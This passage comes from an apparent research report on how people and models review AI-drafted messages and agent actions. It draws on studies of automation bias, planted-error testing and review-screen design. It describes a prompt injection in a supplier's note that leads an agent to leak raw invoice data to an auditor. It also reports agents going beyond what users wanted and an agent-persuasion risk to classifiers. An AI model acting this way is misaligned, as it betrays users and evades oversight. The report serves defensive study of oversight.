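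*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

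*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on tissue samples, found a much smaller effect. Medical experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Making their own estimate first may also have protected the experts. People who review drafts normally see the AI's answer first, so their position is closer to the radiologists'.

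**Rare errors** give a reviewer little reason to keep looking. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that the doctors may have suffered a "vigilance decrement" because most of the drafts were sound. They didn't vary the number of faulty drafts, so their study can't confirm this. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows that detection can fall as errors get rarer even if the reviewer never tires and decides rationally how long to spend looking.

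Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute is less likely to turn up the error than the one before. If reviewers want to minimise the total time spent, including the time that missed errors cost later, they should stop after

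$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger} \quad\text{minutes, with}\quad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of drafts with an error, $c$ is the cost of a missed error in minutes, and $R$ is the time it takes to repair one that the reviewer finds. When $q$ is below $q^\dagger$, checking isn't worth the time at all. Putting $V^*$ into the first formula gives a detection rate of $1 - q^\dagger/q$. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600, so $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%. The best amount of checking is then as follows:

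| Share of drafts with an error | Time spent checking each draft | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% |

In each of the first three rows, 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. Better drafts save the reviewer time, but readers get just as many mistakes until the drafts are good enough to send unchecked.

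Reviewers miss more errors when they think errors are rarer than they are. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong, when the true figure is 10%, will spend 0.8 minutes on each and catch 15% of the errors. About 8.5% of drafts then go out wrong, instead of the 0.85% the reviewer would expect.

Lijo tested how such a mistaken belief affects an AI reviewer checking briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo points out that this isn't direct evidence about people. But four of the doctors' 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, while in the invented figures for the heating company, only 5% of promises and safety answers are harmful errors.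 If people respond to rarity in a similar way, the company's reviewers would do worse than the doctors.

**Loss of skill** develops over months rather than hours. Mitchell and colleagues build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. For example, an employee who used to answer questions about boilers learned by looking things up that one error code can mean different things on different models. After two years of approving the agent's answers, she may have forgotten this, and a colleague who joined last month may never have learned it.

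Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The heating company could have reviewers write some of the safety answers themselves, though this would take time away from reviewing. Their position paper draws its evidence from other studies of automation and AI use, so it doesn't show how quickly reviewers of customer email would lose their skill.

**Fluent text** may persuade the reviewer just as it would persuade the recipient. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, paid participants failed to notice false claims. Reviewers know more than those participants did, but they usually have less time. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but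 found no studies that had tested this directly.

The nearest experimental evidence is about citations rather than style. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice, which raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But the share who resisted incorrect advice fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one.

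A supporting citation made the physicians more willing to follow the model, whether or not the model was right. But the physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, and those already convinced by the answer may have been quicker to see support for it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the heating company's agent adds "according to section 4.2 of your manual" to a false assurance, a reviewer who doesn't open the manual may trust the assurance more because of the reference.

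### Replacing the reviewer with a model

This makes a good case for letting a model do the reviewing. A model doesn't get tired, it can read all 10,000 of the heating company's messages a day, and Anthropic's classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Anthropic acted on this evidence by making auto mode the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

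The experiment supports using a model in place of people who click through requests to run commands, but it doesn't compare the model with someone who reads the requests carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

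In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

One of the classifier's protections would be hard to apply to email. Anthropic removes all of the agent's prose before the classifier sees the case, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier sees the user's request and the agent's commands. A model that reviews email can do without the agent's reasoning and its notes to the reviewer, but it has to read the email itself, which might persuade it.

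The writer and the checker may also miss the same errors. A wrong service record would mislead both, as it would a human reviewer. If both run on the same model, they may misread the same line in the manual. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI systems looked for 100 errors that Litvak had planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems found 93, because different models missed different errors. The company could therefore catch more errors with a checker from a different developer than with a second copy of the agent's model. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, and combining several systems would also combine their false alarms.

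All seven errors that no system found were omissions, made by Litvak deleting something from a paper. Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and asked eight versions of a model-based judge to score both notes in each pair. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time. When it was a missing fact, the figure was only 50–63%, and guessing would give 50%.

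The omissions were hard to find because an omission leaves nothing in the text to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but someone has to redo the research to discover that a brief leaves out the controlling precedent. The heating company's most dangerous email may be one that correctly explains an error code but leaves out the warning to turn the boiler off.

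Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. A checker at the heating company could list the facts from the customer and her service record, such as the two shutdowns and the guarantee on the last repair, and look for each one in the draft. But it could check only for facts in those sources, and a useful email leaves out most of a service record.

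People aren't clearly better than models at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and outright errors. The improved models caught about the same share in the medical notes, though the tasks were different. It would be wrong to keep a human reviewer on the assumption that they will notice what the model can't.

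No test has yet had people and models review the same messages to customers, with the same records and a count of false alarms. Until someone runs one, the heating company could sensibly have a model check every draft while people keep reading the promises and safety answers. The model can check most of the messages that nobody would otherwise read, and it may catch contradictions with the records that a tired person would miss.

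However, adding the model could change how people review. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and the model removes 90% of those errors, leaving 1% of drafts with one. On Lijo's figures, a reviewer who adjusts to the lower rate would cut her checking time from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, and 0.85% of drafts would still go out with an error, the same as before. If the company wants fewer errors, it has to keep reviewers reading for longer than the lower error rate seems to justify.

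### Planted errors

A company can test its reviewers by planting errors. Someone adds a known mistake to a sound draft and places the draft in the queue among the real ones. The share of planted errors that a reviewer catches is an estimate of her detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

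A handful of planted drafts isn't enough to judge a reviewer. If a reviewer catches the errors in 12 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. At one planted draft per working day, collecting 100 results for one reviewer takes about five months, and the reviewer's skill may change in that time.

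The company also needs to count the sound drafts that the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error but hold up every customer. Fox and colleagues make this point about automated checkers. One of their methods had the best signal for omissions, but when it was set to flag a note for even one apparently missing fact, it also flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

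The company can then use the measured rate instead of the invented 60% when it estimates how often the agent makes errors. If reviewers find three harmful errors in 100 safety answers but catch only a third of such errors, there were probably about nine, six of which went out to customers.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the agent's own. Wrong prices are easy to plant but also easy to spot, so a test made up of them would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Missing warnings and unsupported assurances are better errors to plant, and engineers' reports of what customers were wrongly told would supply realistic examples. Even then, the test can't include a kind of error that nobody at the company has noticed yet.

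Reading 100 planted drafts costs $200 at the company's rates, and someone who knows boilers has to write them. Anthropic's test was harmless because approving the command had no effect, and the heating company's queue must likewise block planted drafts from being sent, whatever the reviewer decides. It is safest to base each draft on an old case, so that no customer is waiting for the answer.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. If five of 100 safety answers are already wrong, adding one faulty draft barely changes the error rate, but adding five nearly doubles it. Reviewers who know errors are more common may read more carefully, which helps customers while the planting continues, but they may catch a smaller share of errors after it stops.

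Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to evaluate performance. A reviewer whose score affects her job has a reason to look for signs that a draft was planted to test her, such as an old date or a customer she has already dealt with, instead of checking whether the advice is right. The company can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors, promptly showing them the ones they missed, and keeping the results out of decisions about pay.

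## What the reviewer should be shown

A reviewer can read every word of a draft and still miss an error if the evidence for it is somewhere else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains a prompt injection that leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

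If the user approves the request, the auditor gets data that the user wanted to hold back. Nothing in the request shows this. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

An ordinary approval prompt shows only the next action, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. A full log of the agent's steps would, but the user would have to connect the file with a line from several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that displays this connection, following four principles:

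1. Restate the user's restriction in the user's own words, here "summary totals only".
2. Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a recorder outside the agent, so the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's description.
3. State the combined consequence. In the example, the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The screen leaves it to the reviewer to decide whether this breaks the restriction.
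4. Link each claim to its evidence. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind the statement, and any gap in the record appears as a gap.

### Four versions of the same request

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each volunteer one of four screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction, for 960 decisions in total.

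| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

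Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The last screen organised the same facts differently, so any further improvement has to come from that change. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that reorganising the facts helps. A study would need roughly 460 unsafe requests per screen, rather than the 120 in this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight points, even if every decision were independent.

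The reorganised screen saved volunteers about five seconds per decision compared with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

The reorganised screen also took twice as long per decision as the short description, and volunteers using it refused more legitimate requests. Suppose the heating company's reviewers had the same error rates on its 100 daily promises and safety answers, five of which are harmful. Each day, moving from the worst screen to the best would stop about 1.5 more harmful messages, worth $7,700 at the company's invented figures, but reviewers would spend 28 more minutes reading and wrongly hold up five or six more sound drafts. That would be worthwhile, but the company can't count on it, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues expect people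 who rarely see a violation to approve requests out of habit.

The volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequence. In practice, software has to work out the consequence by tracking where the data came from, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately. Of 120 actions that would have broken a restriction, it flagged 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence on six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the monitor could block actions, two small open-weight models carried out unsafe actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

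The monitor caught 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when the record was complete, but only 64% when parts of the record were missing.

All of these violations concern who may receive which data. A reviewer can check that from a record of the agent's steps, but can't tell from it whether a sentence is false, misleading or manipulative. Even a complete log would contain nothing about the condition of a customer's boiler, and the customer hasn't set any restriction that the screen could repeat. The four principles are a sensible starting point for reviewing messages, but nobody has tested them on messages that could harm readers through what they say.

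### Making an error cheaper to find

Showing reviewers more information helps only if they use it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

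They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and tedious to solve by hand, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. The same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably because following the list took nearly as much effort as solving the maze. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

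Lijo's model of checking suggests that reviewers could catch many more errors if the screen helped them find errors faster. With 1% of drafts wrong, it was worth spending only 0.8 minutes on each, which caught 15% of the errors. If a better screen halved the average time needed to find an error, each minute of checking would be more useful, so it would be worth spending 2.1 minutes on each draft, and the reviewer would catch 58% of the errors.

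A maze is unusually easy to check, though, because a wrong path always crosses a wall and anyone who looks at the path can see where. A false sentence in an email can be harder to spot, because the document shown beside it may be genuine but not quite relevant to the claim.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found less encouraging results with a more realistic task. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent answers questions using a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the people supervising it noticed.

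After several trial designs, the final screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half with this screen and half with the ordinary record of the agent's steps.

| | Ordinary record | New screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
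| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. Participants found errors faster with the new screen, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right. With only 12 participants, all three differences are uncertain, though the difference in confidence is the hardest to explain by chance.

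Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are suspicious of the green check marks beside completed requirements. They had placed the marks by hand according to the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete also got one. In an earlier round, participants had often accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable.

Asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't reliably reveal the errors they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents' work, participants who had failed to resolve a hidden defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. A company that sent a second reviewer only the drafts the first was unsure about would miss most errors of this kind.

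### A review screen for one email

This report proposes a screen for reviewing the email to the customer whose boiler has shut off twice since its last repair, but much of that screen is untested.

The customer's question appears at the top, exactly as she wrote it, because an agent that misread it would probably also summarise it wrongly. The company's rule for this kind of message appears below it, such as "Do not say that a boiler is safe unless an engineer has inspected it since the fault." Showing the rule adapts the restated restriction in Hossain and colleagues' design. They tested their four principles together, so nobody knows how much this one contributes.

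The reviewer then sees the whole draft, with the recipient, attachment and link as the mail program will send them. Fixed checks have already covered the attachment and link, so the reviewer needn't spend time on them.

Each factual claim in the draft has its source beside it:

| Sentence in the draft | What the screen shows beside it |
| --- | --- |
| Your $60 refund is on its way. | Payment record: $60 refunded today |
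| The warranty on your boiler ended in March. | Warranty file: ended in March. Repair invoice: separate guarantee on the last repair, still valid |
| A new boiler costs $3,200 including installation. | Price list: $3,200 including installation |
| You can go on using the old one until the installer comes. | No source found. Last inspection: the repair visit, before both shutdowns |

The reviewer can confirm the refund and the price at a glance, which leaves her more time for the warranty and the boiler. The last row is the most useful because it shows that nobody has looked at the boiler since it began shutting off.

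Some evidence supports this kind of display. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot analyse records of visits to an online shop. If it reported that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchases, a reader could hover over the figure to see which users it covered and how the chatbot had calculated it. In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with this display than with no explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate. However, they did not have to decide whether to send anything, and Law works for Adaptive Machines, a company that helped develop the technique.

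*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 81 participants in which an idealised display of how many claims in a text had been verified helped people tell true text from fabricated text. Participants without the display showed no detectable ability to do so.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an audit of commercial AI search engines that found citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. It also describes a subtler problem in papers written by AI research agents, where a number appears in the source but belongs to a different quantity. The heating company's price list might list $3,200 as the price of a smaller boiler, or of the right boiler without installation. The screen should therefore show the whole line of the price list, including the model and what the price covers.

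A short extract can also lack the context a reviewer needs. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people tested such extracts. One extract named a police officer under the heading "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force. When the extracts weren't enough, participants often went back to searching the document by keyword. Each source on the screen should therefore open the full record at the relevant passage.

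The company also has to decide which software picks the sources. If the agent picks them, the reviewer sees only the evidence that the agent relied on. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study made this complaint about web agents' citations. A fixed program can use the customer's account number to look up the refund, the warranty and the price. Dividing free text into claims takes a language model, which may overlook one, so the whole draft stays visible, and the software labels any sentence it couldn't match "No source found" instead of leaving the source blank.

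The screen also marks promises, here the refund and the quoted price. Promises need a different check from statements of fact because the reviewer has to ask whether the company is willing to be bound by them. None of these experiments tested marking promises, so this is only a proposal.

A separate box lists relevant facts that the draft leaves out. For this email, those facts are the guarantee on the last repair and the lack of any inspection since the shutdowns. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and one praised the only design that showed this.

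But marking an omission may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written answers about scientific papers using two screens. One showed ordinary citations. The other matched each claim to evidence in the papers and marked unsupported claims and omitted findings. Participants trusted the AI less after using the second screen, but they didn't edit the text significantly more. They were short of time and found the screen cluttered. If the heating company listed every fact from a fourteen-year service record that the email left out, reviewers would probably ignore the list. The list should include only facts relevant to safety or money, even though software will sometimes choose them badly.

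The screen should also show the customer's known circumstances, but only those that matter to the advice. A sentence that is merely careless for most households could be deadly in a home where the boiler shares a wall with a bedroom, and an elderly customer may have no other heating. This is also a proposal. The nearest evidence concerns agents, which booked harmful appointments even though they had read the decisive fact about the client a few pages earlier.

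A statement just above the buttons gives the combined consequence: "This email tells a customer that she can keep using her boiler. The boiler has shut off twice since an engineer last inspected it." Like the statement about the invoices, it contains no verdict. Because both facts are already on the screen, the best available estimate of what the statement adds is the experiment's 7.9 points, which is uncertain and comes from a different kind of task.

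The reviewer can approve, edit, reject or escalate the draft. When Magentic-UI asked people to approve an action, several wanted to suggest an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting it. An edit button would let the reviewer do this, for example by deleting the sentence about using the boiler and adding an instruction to keep it switched off until an engineer has seen it. Rejecting the draft returns it to the agent or to an employee who writes a new one. Escalating sends it to somebody with more knowledge or authority, such as a gas engineer. The escalate button is a proposal, but without it, a reviewer who doesn't know whether the boiler is safe would have to guess or delay the reply.

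### AI verdicts, critiques and summaries

The screen described so far shows evidence and leaves the judgement to the reviewer. An AI model could also give its own opinion of the draft, which would save time. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The researchers asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about articles on endangered animals, and arranged for about 30% of them to be wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and another read an AI's explanation of the answer.

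| What participants could consult | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the groups' average accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (81–86%), because people who read the AI's explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers. A company with far fewer than 30% of its drafts wrong would be even less likely to notice that its reviewers had stopped catching errors if it tracked only overall accuracy.

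Irons and colleagues had told the AI to justify each answer, which made its explanations an especially poor guide to errors, although for some wrong answers the AI explained why they were wrong. Passages also have a weakness. When answers drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over the group with passages could have been due to chance. Advice about a boiler often combines the manual, the service record and the customer's description, so three short extracts may not be enough to judge it.

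*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested an AI assistant that was meant to find the truth instead of defending an answer. The assistant searched the web to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. On its own, it judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an average human rater. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, so the researchers showed people different parts of its output as they judged those sentences.

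Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters. They did much better when the verdict was correct (86%, against 71% unaided) but worse when it was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. Quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

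The raters then got better with practice. In a later round, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate than they were with no help. A screen that helps the heating company's new reviewers may therefore make them less accurate a year later.

A critique, in which a model points out specific flaws, might be easier to check than a verdict. A reviewer can check "No engineer has inspected this boiler since it shut off" against the service record, but she has to take the model's word for "This email is unsafe". The evidence so far is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also showed raters two opposing cases, one arguing that a sentence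 was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy.

If the heating company shows critiques, each should identify a sentence in the draft and link to a record. The screen shouldn't display "No problems found", which would work like a green check mark on the whole email. Leaving the message out only partly helps, because reviewers will soon learn that no critiques means the model found nothing wrong.

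The company could avoid this by hiding the model's verdict until the reviewer has decided. If she approves a draft the model flagged, the software holds it for a second reviewer. The model can then catch some of her mistakes without influencing her first reading. But the second reviewer will know that the model flagged the draft, and false alarms will delay some good emails.

A reviewer can't read fourteen years of service records for every email, so she needs a summary, but the summary can repeat the agent's mistakes. One participant testing Magentic-UI believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping basket, although the basket contained only two. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement of the consequence could cause the automation bias that their screen is meant to prevent. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice such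 an error.

The heating company can run that test itself by planting errors, some in the draft and others in the material shown beside it, such as a summary that leaves out the second shutdown or a price from the wrong line of the list. The correct record has to be one click away for the test to be fair. If reviewers catch fewer errors with the summary than with the records alone, the company should remove the summary, however much time it saves.

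## Recommendations: when the decision-maker is the safeguard

A recommendation changes nothing until somebody follows it. When the heating company's agent advises a customer to replace her boiler, she keeps the old boiler and her $3,200 until she decides to buy. So it seems natural to treat advice as less risky than action, and to see the person who decides as the safeguard. People seem to share this view. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants were more likely to refuse an AI's help altogether when it would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task.

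But a recommendation works by changing the judgement of the person who is supposed to check it. The $100 ceiling on refunds stays the same whatever the agent asks for, but a person's idea of the right answer can shift towards the one she has just read.

The protection a decision-maker offers depends on who she is. Suppose the agent also reads warranty claims and advises the company's claims handler on whether to pay them. She has dealt with hundreds of claims and can open the records, and the company can train her and measure her decisions. But if she wrongly refuses a claim, the loss falls on a customer who never saw the advice.

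The customer with the old boiler decides alone and for herself. She may buy only two boilers in her life, she can't see the company's records, and the company can't train her. The company also earns more if she replaces the boiler than if she repairs it.

### Biased advice about job applicants

In hiring, as with the warranty claims, an employee decides about somebody else. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct an AI's racial bias when they make the final choice.

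Researchers recruited 528 people online and gave them a job description and five CVs. Two belonged to white men and two to men who were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. These four candidates were equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, first without advice and then with recommendations from a simulated AI.

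The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. The moderate bias either matches the rate at which three real language models preferred white candidates or reverses it.

| The AI's recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
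| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly, in either direction. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were affected. When the AI recommended no white candidates for these jobs, their chance of choosing mostly white candidates was 44.6 percentage points lower than without advice.

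The participants weren't professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job. Because the four candidates were equally good, participants had little reason to resist the AI and may have used it to break a tie. They would probably resist more if it passed over a clearly better candidate. But checking decisions one at a time wouldn't reveal this kind of bias, because any three qualified people make a defensible shortlist. The pattern appears only across many shortlists.

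Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and status. Taking the test seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't count on it.

### Wrong advice to doctors

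Training doesn't fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

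Doctors who were offered sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who were offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

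Only part of that gap comes from doctors being misled, because the comparison group had correct advice on the three flawed cases. A doctor who rejected every error might still have scored lower than a colleague who had that help. To measure the harm from bad advice, an experiment also needs doctors who get no advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, but people who saw its suggestion with an explanation did so only 8% of the time. Over all the questions, the AI raised correct choices from 42% to 56%, so an employer who looked only at the average would miss the harm done when the AI was wrong.

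Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted what a chatbot wrote. They could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had its report from the notes of those who didn't, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption. It is weaker evidence about whether doctors copied errors, because a few copied mistakes would barely change the pattern. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

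### People and AI together

Experiments don't, on average, support the hope that an employee and an agent will correct each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI, but hurt when the AI was better.

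In one trial from the same year, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who used the model scored 76% and those who didn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis wasn't generative, so its conclusion might have gone out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI and an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

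AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data behind the new figures, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments. Picking the better partner after measuring both also tends to overstate that partner's performance when the measurements are noisy, which may account for part of the shortfall.

This suggests that the agent's advice would probably improve the claims handler's decisions. If the agent is more accurate than she is, though, her corrections may do more harm than good on average. That is a reason to give her the parts of the work she does better, rather than to remove her, since an average can hide a few very expensive mistakes. In Vaccaro and colleagues' exploratory analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. For example, the agent could check dates and paperwork and leave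 the handler to judge whether a customer had misused the boiler.

### Protecting the employee's own judgement

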